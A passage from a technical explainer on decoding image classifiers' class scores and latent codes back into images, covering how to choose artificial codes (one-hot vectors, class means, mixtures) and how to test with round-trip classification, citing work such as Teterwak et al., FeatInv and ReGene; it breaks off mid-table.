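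Yang and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not report whether the classifier assigned each decoded face to the intended person. All the decoded faces were frontal, although the FaceScrub photographs show people from various angles. They had deliberately chosen a dataset of mostly frontal faces for the decoder, which may explain the pose.

#### Logits in place of probabilities

Yang and colleagues found that the decoder worked better when they converted the probabilities back to logits. Softmax squeezes scores of any size into the range from 0 to 1, which makes differences among the small ones hard to detect. They used the formula

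z = log p + c

where c is a constant learned along with the decoder. In the ten-digit example from the first section, softmax turned logits of 6, 3 and 0 into probabilities whose natural logarithms are −0.07, −3.07 and −6.07. Adding 6.07 recovers the logits. The exact constant differs from image to image, so a single c recovers the logits only up to a shift that is the same for every class. Softmax ignores such a shift.

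The logarithm of 1 is 0, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the formula turns an exact one-hot vector for 530 people into a code with 529 infinite entries. Truncated training vectors have the same problem. The paper gives no rule for the zeros, but at least two are reasonable. A programmer could replace each zero with a tiny probability such as 0.000001, whose logarithm is −13.8, or apply the formula before truncating, which puts ordinary zeros in the other 529 entries. These rules give very different codes, so anyone repeating the experiment should apply the same rule to the training codes and the handwritten ones.

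### Training the classifier and decoder together

A developer who still controls the classifier can train it and the decoder together by adding the reconstruction error to the classification loss. The classifier then learns to keep details in its output that help the decoder. Yang and colleagues compared this with training the decoder afterwards. They used half of each dataset for training, which is why the FaceScrub accuracies below are lower than the earlier 85.7%.

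| Training | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub reconstruction loss | MNIST accuracy | MNIST reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier first, then decoder | 78.3% | 0.1072 | 99.4% | 0.3120 |
| Both together | 76.8% | 0.0085 | 99.2% | 0.0197 |
| Classifier first, then decoder with CelebA added | 78.3% | 0.0083 | not tested | not tested |

Joint training cut the reconstruction loss by more than a factor of ten but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on FaceScrub and 0.2 on MNIST. On FaceScrub, giving the decoder extra photographs reduced the loss just as much without changing the classifier. This is the better option for inspecting an existing classifier, because joint training produces a different classifier and the prototypes would describe that one.

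*Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) extended joint training to every layer. Its decodable neural network has one decoder, which must reconstruct the input from the activations (internal values) of each layer in turn. On images, the network's accuracy was 97.8% on MNIST, against 97.1% for a standard network, and both scored 90.8% on CelebA. On two speech datasets, its accuracy was about one point lower than the standard network's. Training took about six times as long.

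Images decoded from deeper layers can differ more from the input. In a network trained to recognise hats, the decoded celebrities still wear hats, but their face shape and hair colour vary. The images move towards a class prototype because they keep the features the task requires and lose some of the individual's other features. They can also expose an error, as when the network wrongly classified a man as not wearing a hat and the hat disappeared from the images as decoding moved through the layers.

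Wu and colleagues point out that good reconstruction does not ensure that the classifier gives a decoded image its original label. Their second version trains for this by feeding the decoded image back into the classifier and adding a loss if the classifier fails to return the true label. This process can be repeated several times. Accuracy stayed at the level of a standard network, with 97.5% on MNIST and 90.8% on CelebA.

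Unlike the designs in the previous section, this version includes the round trip in training. It still covers only codes that come from real images, and Wu and colleagues used it to measure the network's uncertainty, not to decode class codes written by hand. Because the classifier also trains on the decoded images, it may learn to accept the decoder's mistakes. High round-trip agreement would then be less informative than it is for a classifier that never trained with the decoder.

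### Decoders that return many images

Apart from the logit decoder with random inputs mentioned in the first section, the decoders so far return one image per code, although many images could have produced that code. Adding random numbers to the decoder's input does not solve this by itself. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that the training data contain only one image for each code, so producing several would not lower their loss. The solution is to model the whole distribution of images that fit a code. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) does this with an autoregressive model, which generates an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones.

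In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) used an invertible network, whose calculation can run exactly in either direction.

1. Train an autoencoder on the images. Its code, z̄, has to contain nearly everything needed to rebuild an image, including details that the classifier discards.
2. Train an invertible network t that receives z̄ and the classifier's code z. Its output v = t(z̄ | z) should follow a standard normal distribution whatever z is, so v holds only the information that is missing from z.
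3. To decode a classifier code z, draw a random v and run t backwards to get z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z).
4. Pass z̄ to the autoencoder's decoder, and repeat with a new v for another image.

Features that stay the same across the images come from the classifier's code, and features that vary are ones it has discarded. Rombach and colleagues used this comparison to study FaceNet, a face recognition network. For photographs of people with glasses, the glasses remained visible across the images at every layer, so FaceNet was using them to identify people. It may therefore fail to recognise someone who puts glasses on. A single decoded face with glasses could not have shown that FaceNet was using them, because the decoder might have added them by chance.

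Rombach and colleagues compared image quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the feature statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. On animal photographs, their method scored 26.4 when decoding from AlexNet's logits, against 36.1 for the three-loss decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox. When decoding from the probabilities after softmax, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6, respectively.

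The older decoder therefore failed almost completely on probabilities, even though softmax removes only a constant shift from the logits. The probabilities still contained the remaining information, but probably in differences too small for the decoder to use. This supports the conversion that Yang and colleagues recommend. However, FID does not measure whether each image belongs to the right class, and Rombach and colleagues used codes computed from images, including altered ones, rather than one-hot codes.

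#### Diffusion models

More recent work uses diffusion models as decoders. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, and a code can guide each step. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) splits the decoder's input into a code of 512 numbers and a noise map. On faces, changing the noise map altered only details such as hair and skin, while changing the code produced a different person. The encoder and decoder were trained together, so the model cannot be attached to an existing classifier without changes.

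*FeatInv* (2025) works with existing classifiers. It takes a diffusion model that already generates high-quality images and trains it to use a classifier's feature maps as input. These maps are grids of values that record which features appear where in an image. *FeatInv* can decode the last feature maps of ResNet50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, three widely used image networks. It can also decode partly artificial codes, showing how the image changes when those maps are edited to strengthen or weaken a concept.

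Pretrained generators now do much of what Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder had to learn from scratch, and their images are far more realistic. However, *Readout Representation* (2025) still uses an older method, optimising a separate image for each code, to visualise two large general-purpose image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. For CLIP, this was unstable and often gave an image of a single colour.

*FeatInv* is harder to use for class prototypes because no single coordinate of a feature map represents a class. The classifier computes its class scores from the map, and many different maps can give the same scores. To make a prototype of "5", a researcher would have to construct an entire feature map. With a decoder trained on truncated class scores, they would only have to set one entry.

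## Choosing the values of the artificial code

The usual artificial code is a one-hot vector, which is easy to write but may be unlike any code the decoder trained on. HitNet avoids this problem by fixing the code's values before training, and truncated training exposes the decoder to codes with a single non-zero entry. With other decoders, the researcher has to examine real codes and write one that resembles them.

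### One-hot vectors read as logits

Read as probabilities, a one-hot vector for the digit 5 stands for an image that is certainly a 5. If the decoder expects logits, the same ten numbers stand for something else. Softmax gives the 5 a probability of

e / (e + 9) = 23%

and each of the other digits 8.5%. With 1,000 classes, the intended class gets e / (e + 999), or 0.27%. A classifier that gave these scores to a photograph would have almost no idea what was in it.

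If all the other entries are zero, the entry a that gives the intended class a probability p among K classes is

a = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(K − 1)

For a probability of 99%, a must be about 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

Raising the entry corrects the probability but leaves the zeros in place, and a logit of zero does not mean that there is no evidence for the class. Suppose that real 5s typically get a logit of 9 for the 5 and −4 for each of the other digits. A one-hot vector, with 1 for the 5 and 0 for the rest, is then eight points too low for the 5 and four points too high for every other digit.

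Real logits also vary much more than one-hot vectors do. For ten ImageNet classes, *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* measured the distance between each image's vector of 1,000 logits and the mean for its class. The average distance was 42.3 for a standard network and 43.8 for one trained to resist adversarial noise. Any two one-hot vectors are only 1.4 apart, so the one-hot codes for all 1,000 classes lie far closer together than the codes of two photographs of the same class usually do. Since small changes to the logits made only small changes to the decoded images, a decoder for such a network would probably turn all 1,000 one-hot codes into nearly the same picture.

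### Sign, scale and offset

The sign, scale and offset of a code are separate choices. The table starts from a ten-class code that gives the 5 a probability of 99% and changes one of these choices at a time.

| Code | Entry for 5 | Other nine entries | Probability of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 6.8 | 0 | 99% |
| Sign reversed | −6.8 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Scale doubled | 13.6 | 0 | 99.999% |
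| Offset lowered by 4 | 2.8 | −4 | 99% |

Since softmax ignores the offset, the probability cannot reveal a wrong one, but a wrong offset can still change the decoded image.

The codes of real images determine the sign, scale and offset of the artificial code. The sign is the direction in which the class coordinate moves for real 5s, which was negative in some runs of the gradient-routed VAE. The scale is how far it moves, and the offset is the usual value of the other entries. The 99% target is only a convenience. If the classifier gives most real 5s a probability of 99.99%, a code for 99% represents a 5 with unusually low classifier confidence.

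### Scores that rise together

Even with the right sign, scale and offset, a code that gives all the wrong classes the same score is unrealistic. An image of a 3 tends to raise the score for 8 as well, because the two digits share most of their curves. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how much information the scores for wrong classes contain. A classifier may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. Both probabilities are close to zero, but a ratio of 1,000 between them means that the logits for 3 and 7 differ by 6.9, in opposite directions for the two images. A one-hot vector leaves out this difference because it gives 3 and 7 the same value.

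The same pattern appears in larger sets of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (2024) found that images of leopards also score highly for tiger, and images of televisions for clock. This held in the logits of a single image as well as on average. Hinton and colleagues grouped the 15,000 classes of a Google dataset by how their predictions varied together, and one group contained bridges, viaducts and chimneys.

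It is safer to measure the code's other entries on real images than to fill them in from a table of which classes a network confuses. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared one network's confusions with the similarities in another network's softmax scores and found an average overlap of about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so confusions give only a coarse picture of which scores should be high. Theory doesn't supply the missing values either. Hinton and colleagues point out that training hardly constrains the most negative logits, which may be noisy or may carry useful information.

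### The length of a VAE's codes

The length of a VAE's code matters, although the softmax calculation doesn't apply to it. A code's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a one-hot vector has length 1. If ten coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution, their squares average 1, so the typical length is √10, or about 3.16. Only about one in 5,800 draws (0.017%) has a length of 1 or less.

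Yet the probability density, or probability per unit of volume, is highest at the origin, where it is about 148 times as high as at a distance of 3.16. Randomly drawn codes still rarely fall near the origin because there is very little volume there. In ten dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the tenth power of its radius, so a ball of radius 3.16 has 100,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. As the distance from the origin increases, the density falls but the available volume grows. According to *Gaussian measures in high dimension* (2018), the two effects balance at a distance of √(n − 1) for n coordinates, so the most common length for ten coordinates is 3.

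For a decoder trained on samples, the share of draws that fall in a region usually matters more than the density there, because the training loss is an average over draws. Hardly any draws are near the origin. In one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, only about ten codes would have a length below 1. The decoder can therefore come to rely on properties that nearly all its inputs share, including their length.

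Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, demonstrated this with large image generators that turn normally distributed noise into pictures. Decoding the point of highest density failed. A random draw rescaled to the most likely length still gave a realistic image, but a vector of that length with the same number in every position did not. They conclude that a code also has to resemble a random draw in statistics other than length.

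This rules out scaling a one-hot vector to a length of 3.16. The other nine coordinates would still be zero, and all nine fall within 0.1 of zero in only about one in eight billion real draws.

The problem is less severe in a small VAE than in a generator with thousands of coordinates. With ten coordinates, the density is higher around a one-hot vector than around a typical draw, and about 60 times as many draws lie within a distance of 1. The decoder may therefore handle the one-hot vector without difficulty. But the nearby draws have small norms and probably come from several classes, so the decoded image may blend those classes.

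All these figures assume that the codes of real images follow the normal distribution exactly. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, warns that they often don't. A latent space may have more dimensions than the data need, which leaves dead zones where the normal distribution predicts codes but training produced none. A code of ordinary length can still fall in one of these zones.

### Codes made from real images

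Instead of writing a code from scratch, one can derive it from the codes of real images. Several methods do this, and they fail in different circumstances.

#### The mean of a class

The mean code of all 5s has the right sign and offset, and it includes the average score for every other digit. It also leaves out the differences between individual 5s, as a prototype should.

But averaging can shorten a code too much. In White's example, nearly all codes with 100 normal coordinates have a length close to 10, but the point halfway between two of them has a length of about 7, because values that differ in sign partly cancel. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) gives the general factor as 1/√2. For the mean of K independent codes, the factor is 1/√K, so the mean of 25 codes is a fifth as long as one code.

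Bodin and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator. They converted ImageNet photographs into the noise that would generate them, averaged three to 25 of these codes from the same class, and generated images from the averages. A separate classifier assigned only 0.286% of the images to the right class. Rescaling the same averages to the expected length raised this to 44.6%. Their method, which divides a weighted sum of zero-centred codes by the square root of the sum of squared weights, reached 46.3%.

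The same correction can do harm when the codes have class coordinates. Suppose that in the codes of real 5s the sixth entry averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other nine average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A typical code then has a length of about 3.6, but the mean has a length of only 2 because the other nine entries cancel in the average. Stretching the mean to 3.6 would raise its sixth entry, which was already correct, from 2 to 3.6, more than three standard deviations above the average for real 5s.

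A mean can also fall between clusters. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and some without. If the codes of these two kinds are near (3, 2) and (3, −2), their mean is (3, 0), which may not be the code of any 7. The prototypes described earlier that looked like two overlaid digits had this problem.

The space between two clusters may even belong to another class. In *Classify and Generate*, Gopalakrishnan, Singh and colleagues (2020) plotted the codes of an ordinary autoencoder and found that the line between two 4s passed through the 9s. They used t-SNE, which flattens codes into two dimensions and distorts distances, so the line on the plot may not match a straight line through the codes. But the images decoded between two 4s were also blurry, while those decoded from a classifier's codes remained clear 4s.

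Averaging codes is therefore safer in some layers than in others. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* took 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each pair from a single class, and checked whether the classifier predicted that class all along the straight line between their codes. It did for all 25 pairs in the last layer, but for only 14 in an intermediate layer. The other 11 pairs could be joined within their class only by a curved path. The sample is small and comes from one network, but the result fits the last layer's role, which is to make the classes separable by flat boundaries.

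Finally, the mean includes anything else that is common in the class. In CelebA, women make up 58% of the photographs but about 65% of the smiling faces. White computed a direction for smiling by subtracting the mean code of unsmiling faces from the mean code of smiling ones. When he used it to remove smiles, the faces also became more masculine. Repeating some photographs to balance the groups before averaging removed the effect. A researcher who wants to expose a bias in the data might prefer to leave the groups unbalanced.

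#### The most central real image

Using the code of a real image avoids the gaps between clusters, because the encoder produced that code. The natural choice is the image whose code is nearest to the class mean.

When codes are long, even the real image whose code is closest to the mean is far from it. Among 1,000 codes with 100 independent standard normal coordinates, nearly all lie about 10 from the mean, and the closest is still almost 8 away. Its image will therefore have nearly as many individual quirks as any other. Decoding that code also adds little as a prototype, since the researcher already has the original image. It is most useful as a control. If the decoder fails on the code of a central real 5, there is no reason to attribute a bad prototype to the artificial code.

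#### A sample from the class's cloud

A researcher can describe the codes of a class by their mean and covariance. The covariance measures how far each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise together. Drawing a random code from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance gives a new example with realistic correlations, and several draws show the variety within the class.

*Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis, with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample* (2020) found that codes drawn close to a class mean gave less varied images than widely scattered codes. It therefore makes sense to stay close to the mean when the goal is a single typical picture.

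Wide sampling is risky when the codes of two classes overlap. In *Improved Balancing GAN*, Huang and Jafari (2020) examined this problem in BAGAN, a method for generating extra images of rare classes. BAGAN trains an autoencoder without labels, then fits a normal distribution to the codes of each class and samples from it. Because the autoencoder isn't trained to separate the classes, similar ones can share a region of the code space. Huang and Jafari report that codes from the shared region produce images that look like a mixture of classes.

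Suppose that along one direction the codes of 4s average −1 and those of 9s average +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the codes drawn for a 4 will fall on the 9s' side of the midpoint. Near the midpoint, the decoder was trained on 4s and 9s with nearly identical codes, so it may draw something in between. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the label attached to each code is unreliable.

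Huang and Jafari address this problem by training with the labels. Their model turns each label into a vector of the same length as the code and multiplies the two entry by entry before decoding, so the decoder receives the class directly. This requires training a new autoencoder. With one that is already trained, the researcher can instead sample closer to the mean or reject any draw whose nearest real codes belong to another class.

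#### A mixture that stays in the class

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues developed ReGene, which mixes the codes of real images under a constraint that keeps the result in the class. It uses convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. ReGene takes the codes from inside a trained classifier and uses one decoder for all classes.

The constraint works because the classifier's final step is linear. Suppose the score w·z + b is positive for codes of 5s and negative for codes of 3s. If the codes of two 5s have scores of 2 and 5, their equal mixture has a score of 3.5. A weighted average of positive numbers is always positive, so the classifier can't assign any mixture of these codes to the 3s. With ten classes, the same argument applies to each pairing of the 5s with another digit. It requires only that the classifier assigned every code in the mixture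 to the 5s.

This guarantee covers only the code. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues offer a second proof that an ideal decoder would turn the mixture into an image from the original distribution, but they confuse averaging two codes with picking one of them at random. Picking at random leaves the distribution of codes unchanged, while averaging narrows it, which is why the halfway point in White's example has a length of 7 instead of 10. A mixture can therefore be on the right side of every boundary and still be unlike the decoder's training codes.

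ReGene keeps a mixture only if the classifier is confident about both the code and the decoded image. The usual threshold is the average confidence on held-out images of that class. A separate classifier assigned at least 90% of the remaining images to the intended class, for mixtures of two, three and five codes. This filter probably raised the figure by discarding failures. Mixtures of more codes generally scored higher, as expected if they lie deeper inside the class.

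Most of the loss in image quality came from the decoder. On CIFAR-10, images decoded from unmixed codes had an FID of 52.7 against the original photographs (lower is better). Mixing the codes made this only slightly worse, at 59.7.

### A procedure for choosing the code

The measurements below take little time once the encoder and decoder exist, and they apply to both logits and VAE codes.

1. **Collect real codes.** Encode images that neither network saw in training, in exactly the format that the decoder receives. If it trained on logits, save logits. If it trained on a VAE's noisy samples, save samples as well as means, because the samples are longer.
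2. **Plot each coordinate by class.** For a ten-number code, this means ten plots with ten distributions in each. The plots for the 5s show the sign and usual size of the class coordinate and the normal level of every other entry. Two peaks in one plot are a warning that the mean may fall between clusters. A single peak in every plot doesn't rule this out, since clusters can be separate in a combination of coordinates.
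3. **Choose a candidate.** The class mean is a reasonable start for codes from a classifier's last layer. Where there are clusters, take the mean of one cluster or mix a few codes that lie close together.
4. **Measure the distance to the nearest real codes.** Compare it with the distance from each real 5 to its own nearest neighbours. If the candidate is farther away than 95% of real 5s are, it is probably outside the range of real codes. Note the classes of the neighbours too, because a code for 5 surrounded by 3s is a poor choice. Check the length separately, since a code near the centre can have close neighbours and still be unusually short.
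5. **Sweep the scale.** Let m be the mean code of all images and c the candidate. Decode m + s(c − m) for values of s from 0 to about 2. At s = 0 the code is the average of every class, at s = 1 it is the candidate, and beyond that it exaggerates what distinguishes the class. Multiplying c itself would change the offset along with the scale.

For codes with thousands of normally distributed coordinates, the fourth step should include a statistical test of normality. Bodin and colleagues found that some codes reproduced their own photograph well but failed such a test, and that mixing those codes often gave poor images.

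The sweep shows how much the image depends on the scale s that the researcher chose. If the decoder produces a 5 from s = 0.7 to s = 1.5, the exact scale hardly matters. If the 5 appears only at s = 1.9, where no real code lies, the image shows how the decoder extrapolates and is weak evidence about the class. The researcher should fix s from the range of real codes before looking at the images, because picking the most convincing 5 afterwards would favour the result they hoped to see.

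## Testing whether the decoded image returns the intended class

A code that lies among the codes of real 5s can still decode to an image that the target classifier labels as a 3. The round trip tests for this by running the classifier on the decoded image. The test needs several codes per class and a comparison with real images, because a single failure could come from an unlucky code, a weak decoder or a mistake in preparing the image.

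### Running the round trip

1. **Choose several codes per class.** Class means, random draws near the mean and mixtures of a few real codes are all suitable. If the decoder also takes random numbers, decode each code with several sets of them.
2. **Decode the codes and prepare the images.** Size, brightness range and colour scaling must match the images the classifier trained on. The diffusion model in *FeatInv*, for example, always produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, which then need resizing to suit each classifier. If a decoder's pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the classifier expects 0 to 1, every class can fail even though both networks work properly.
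3. **Classify the images with the target classifier.** Leave its weights unchanged and save all the logits.
4. **Count the results in a table.** Give each intended class a row and each returned class a column, so that the successes lie on the diagonal.
5. **Record the confidence.** For each row, note the median probability of the returned class, the median probability of the intended class, and the intended class's usual rank.

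The intended class's rank in the classifier's output separates near misses from complete failures. Researchers using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, often count how many images have the right class among the top five. With ten digits, this count is hardly informative because a random ranking would put the intended digit in the top five half the time.

The number of codes limits how precise the result can be. If 16 of 20 codes for a class succeed, the agreement is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Codes that lie close together tend to produce similar pictures, so the true uncertainty is larger.

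### The control: codes of real images

The same test should be run on the codes of real images that neither network saw in training before it is run on any artificial code. The class of each decoded image should be compared with the class that the classifier gave the original image, which may differ from the true label. If the classifier took a handwritten 4 for a 9, its logits represent a 9, so the test succeeds if it also classifies the decoded image as a 9.

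The control shows how well the decoder works with the kind of code it was trained on. If real codes return their class 95% of the time and artificial codes 40% of the time, the artificial codes are the likely problem. If real codes return their class only 45% of the time, the decoder or the image preparation is the first thing to check. Artificial codes can still score higher than the control, because a class mean may lie farther from the boundaries between classes than many real codes do. A decoding error that would change the class of an unusual image may then not change the class of the image decoded from the mean.

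Some decoders pass the control easily. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a diffusion model, used the model to reconstruct real images and compared a classifier's outputs for the reconstructions and the originals. The logits hardly changed, although the model had trouble with small text in the images. Comparing logits is a stricter test than checking whether the top class matches, but these reconstructions preserved many details of the originals, and a code made of ten class scores contains far less information for rebuilding an image.

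*FeatInv* ran a harder version of the control. It used the last feature maps of three classifiers to reconstruct 10,000 validation images, ten from each ImageNet class. In a second version, the decoder received only the average of each feature over all positions in the image. The table shows how often the classifier's top class for the reconstruction matched its top class for the original. The last column is a separate baseline in which the underlying diffusion model generated images from a text prompt naming the class.

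| Classifier | Full feature map | Averaged features | Class name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

These classifiers compute their class scores from the averaged features, so the code completely determined the classifier's answer. Yet the classifier gave that answer for fewer than a quarter of the decoded images, because the decoder failed to put the code's class information into the image.

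The last column shows that ResNet50 recognised more of the images made from a class name than of the reconstructions made from its own features. The comparison is uneven, since a prompt probably produces typical, easy examples while the reconstructions start from whatever the validation photographs showed. Even so, an agreement of 63% does not by itself show that a decoder has captured how a particular classifier represents a class, because a generator with no access to the classifier can do as well.

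Good results on real codes may also not carry over to artificial ones. *FeatInv* includes a few examples in which the decoder received a weighted average of two ConvNeXt feature maps. The decoded image's features usually matched this average least well when the two maps had equal weight, which is when the average was farthest from either real map.

### From ImageNet logits to images and back

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a round-trip test on the kind of decoder a researcher would need for logits written by hand. The team adapted BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that normally makes an image from a class label, by replacing the label with the 1,000 logits that an ImageNet classifier produced for a real photograph.

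The logits z influence every stage of the generator. At each normalisation layer, the generator rescales its internal values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a new scale and shift:

y′ = γ(z) × y + β(z)

Here y is a rescaled value, and two small networks compute γ and β from the logits. The generator's random numbers account for details such as pose and position, which the logits do not determine.

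The discriminator scores an image x together with a set of logits z:

D(x, z) = w₁ · Ψ(x) + (W₂z) · Ψ(x)

Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The first term measures how real the image looks, and the second measures how well it fits the logits. The discriminator learns to raise the total of the two terms for real photographs paired with their own logits and to lower it for generated images, while the generator learns to raise the total for its own images. The generator therefore has to produce images that are realistic and consistent with the logits.

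No generated image passes through the target classifier during this training, so the discriminator has to learn the relation between images and logits from examples. Feeding the generated images back into the classifier is a fair test because the generator was not optimised against the classifier directly.

Teterwak and colleagues ran the test on two versions of ResNet-152, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which makes a classifier robust to small pixel changes designed to fool it. They took 500 images from 50 classes, decoded their logits into new images and classified those. The table shows how often the classifier gave a reconstruction the same class as its original. If the original was misclassified, a match apparently means the same wrong class.

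| Original image | Robust classifier | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 54% | 49.3% |
| Misclassified | 35% | 29.9% |

A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the decoded images keep a lot of class information. But the classifier assigned about half of them to a different class, even when the original was a real photograph that it had recognised correctly.

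Reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked about as faithful as the others, but their agreement was 19 points lower. This may be because misclassified images often lie close to a boundary between classes, where a small decoding error can change the predicted class.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier is more stable. When four people compared reconstructions of 64 images, they chose the one made from the robust classifier's logits as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The round-trip figures are weaker support because the gap between 54% and 49.3% is under five points, and with at most 500 images per classifier, two independent samples could differ by about six points by chance.

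These results set a modest expectation for artificial codes. If a researcher used this decoder on one artificial code for each of 1,000 classes and the classifier assigned 500 of the images to another class, that would not be evidence against the codes, since real ones fail about as often. A code well inside its class might do better than 54%, and a one-hot vector, which resembles none of the training codes, might do much worse. Teterwak and colleagues did not test class codes written by hand.

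The figures also date from 2021 and apply to images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are too small to show many of the details that separate similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The higher figures from *FeatInv* don't show that decoding from logits has improved since then, because *FeatInv* decodes from ResNet50's last feature map, which contains far more information than the 1,000 logits. The map is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position, or 100,352 numbers.

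#### Shifting, scaling and adding noise to the logits

Teterwak and colleagues also altered the logits of real images before decoding them, with the generator's random numbers held fixed.

Adding the same constant to every logit changed the decoded images, even though it does not change the softmax output. For the robust classifier, shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly affected contrast and sharpness, but in one hockey scene three players began to merge into one. For the standard classifier, shifts of up to 0.1 changed some colours, and the largest negative shifts removed some of the content. The offset seems to carry information about the photograph, because brightening an image shifted the robust classifier's logits systematically.

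Multiplying all the logits by a factor between 0.5 and 2 changed almost nothing except contrast and sharpness in the robust classifier's images. In the standard classifier's images, it also slightly altered the content, such as the shape of a coral reef.

Adding independent random noise to each logit changed the content of the decoded images for both classifiers, and far more for the standard one. The noise had a variance of 0.55, so across 1,000 logits it moved the code by about 23 (the square root of 550), roughly half the distance between a typical image's logits and its class mean. Two codes within the normal spread of a class can therefore produce noticeably different images.

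These experiments suggest repeating the round trip with the logits shifted or rescaled. Adding the same constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which logit is largest, so the intended class stays the same. If the classifier labels the decoded image a 5 at one offset and a 3 at another, only the result at the offset of real codes is informative.

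### Realistic copies that lose class information

A different kind of experiment also shows that an image can look right and still lack what a classifier needs. In *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation*, Ding, Han and colleagues (2023) tried to create extra training images for classes with only a few examples. They used GAN inversion, which finds a code that a generative adversarial network can turn back into a given photograph. Editing that code produces new images, for example of the same kind of animal in another pose.

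A classifier that had already learned related classes was trained further on ten images of each new class, then tested for accuracy on real photographs. The table compares training on the ten real images, on unedited inverted copies of them, and on the real images plus 100 edited ones per class.

| Training images | Animal Faces | Flowers | VGGFaces | NABirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 55.4% | 79.4% | 72.1% | 52.6% |
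| Inverted copies | 49.6% | 52.6% | 52.2% | 36.4% |
| Real plus edited | 57.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 45.6% |

The copies closely resemble the originals at a glance and differ only in local details, but replacing the real images with them lowered accuracy on all four datasets. The loss was smallest on Animal Faces, whose classes differ more than those of the other three datasets. Adding the edited images to the real ones helped only on Animal Faces. Ding and colleagues call the problem class inconsistency.

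HyperStyle, an inversion method that adjusts the generator itself to reproduce more of each photograph, had the lowest accuracy of the three methods tested on Animal Faces, at 44.3%, so better visual detail did not solve the misclassification.

These percentages come from a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real photographs. A round-trip test would instead use a fixed classifier to label the decoded images. The trained classifier could also have lost accuracy by learning quirks of the generator. The results are evidence that the copies are poorer examples of their class, but they can't be used to estimate how many an existing classifier would assign to the wrong class.

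### High agreement by design

Some recent generators return the intended class almost every time because the classifier helps make the image. Vaeth et al. (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, use a classifier to steer a diffusion model and report that more than 99% of 1,024 generated images belonged to the target class. Overall image quality fell somewhat, with FID rising by 5.1 points. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) trains a generator so that a fixed classifier returns the desired label. The classifier labelled the resulting images with high confidence, but they looked unlike anything in its training data. Both methods were designed to produce the target class, so high agreement mainly confirms that they worked.

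Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, go further and build the round trip into the network. Each block of their classifier splits its input into two parts, x₀ and x₁, and computes

y = x₀ × s(x₁) + t(x₁)

where s is always positive. To invert the block, one can pick any x₁ and solve for x₀ = (y − t) / s. Suppose the required output is 5. If the chosen x₁ gives s = 2 and t = 1, then x₀ = 2. If another x₁ gives s = 4 and t = 1, then x₀ = 1. Both inputs produce exactly 5. The round trip therefore returns every code perfectly, whether or not the image makes sense.

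A small extra network chooses x₁. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced its output with zeros, the round trip remained exact, but images they generated with the help of a diffusion model drifted in colour, turned black or filled with noise. An exact round trip can therefore produce an image that shows nothing. The round trip is also guaranteed only for their own kind of network. If a researcher trains one to imitate another classifier, that classifier may still assign the image to a different class.

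The main experiment compared the paper's method with one that follows a classifier's gradient, using both to generate faces to match 40 attributes, such as glasses or a hat. Each method matched about 92% of the attributes when judged by the classifier that had guided it. The difference between them appeared only under an independent network, where the paper's method matched 87.9% and the strongest setting of the gradient method matched 73.0%.

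Ehrlich and colleagues' ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Starting from the 1,000 logits of a photograph, their method achieved a 49% overlap with the target's top five classes under an independent ConvNeXt, compared with 71.6% for the gradient method. They attribute the higher figure to adversarial patterns, which trigger a class without depicting it. The gradient method's images were indeed less realistic, with an FID of 50.4 compared with 30.7. But neither method used ConvNeXt for guidance, so patterns that worked only on the guiding classifier would not explain the result. Either the patterns also worked on ConvNeXt, or some of the images contained real features of the class.

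### Reading the table of results

The overall agreement can hide several separate faults, and the pattern of errors helps tell them apart. In the following invented example, a researcher has decoded 20 artificial codes for each digit. The last column gives the number of successes among 20 real codes for the same digit.

| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Median top probability | Control |
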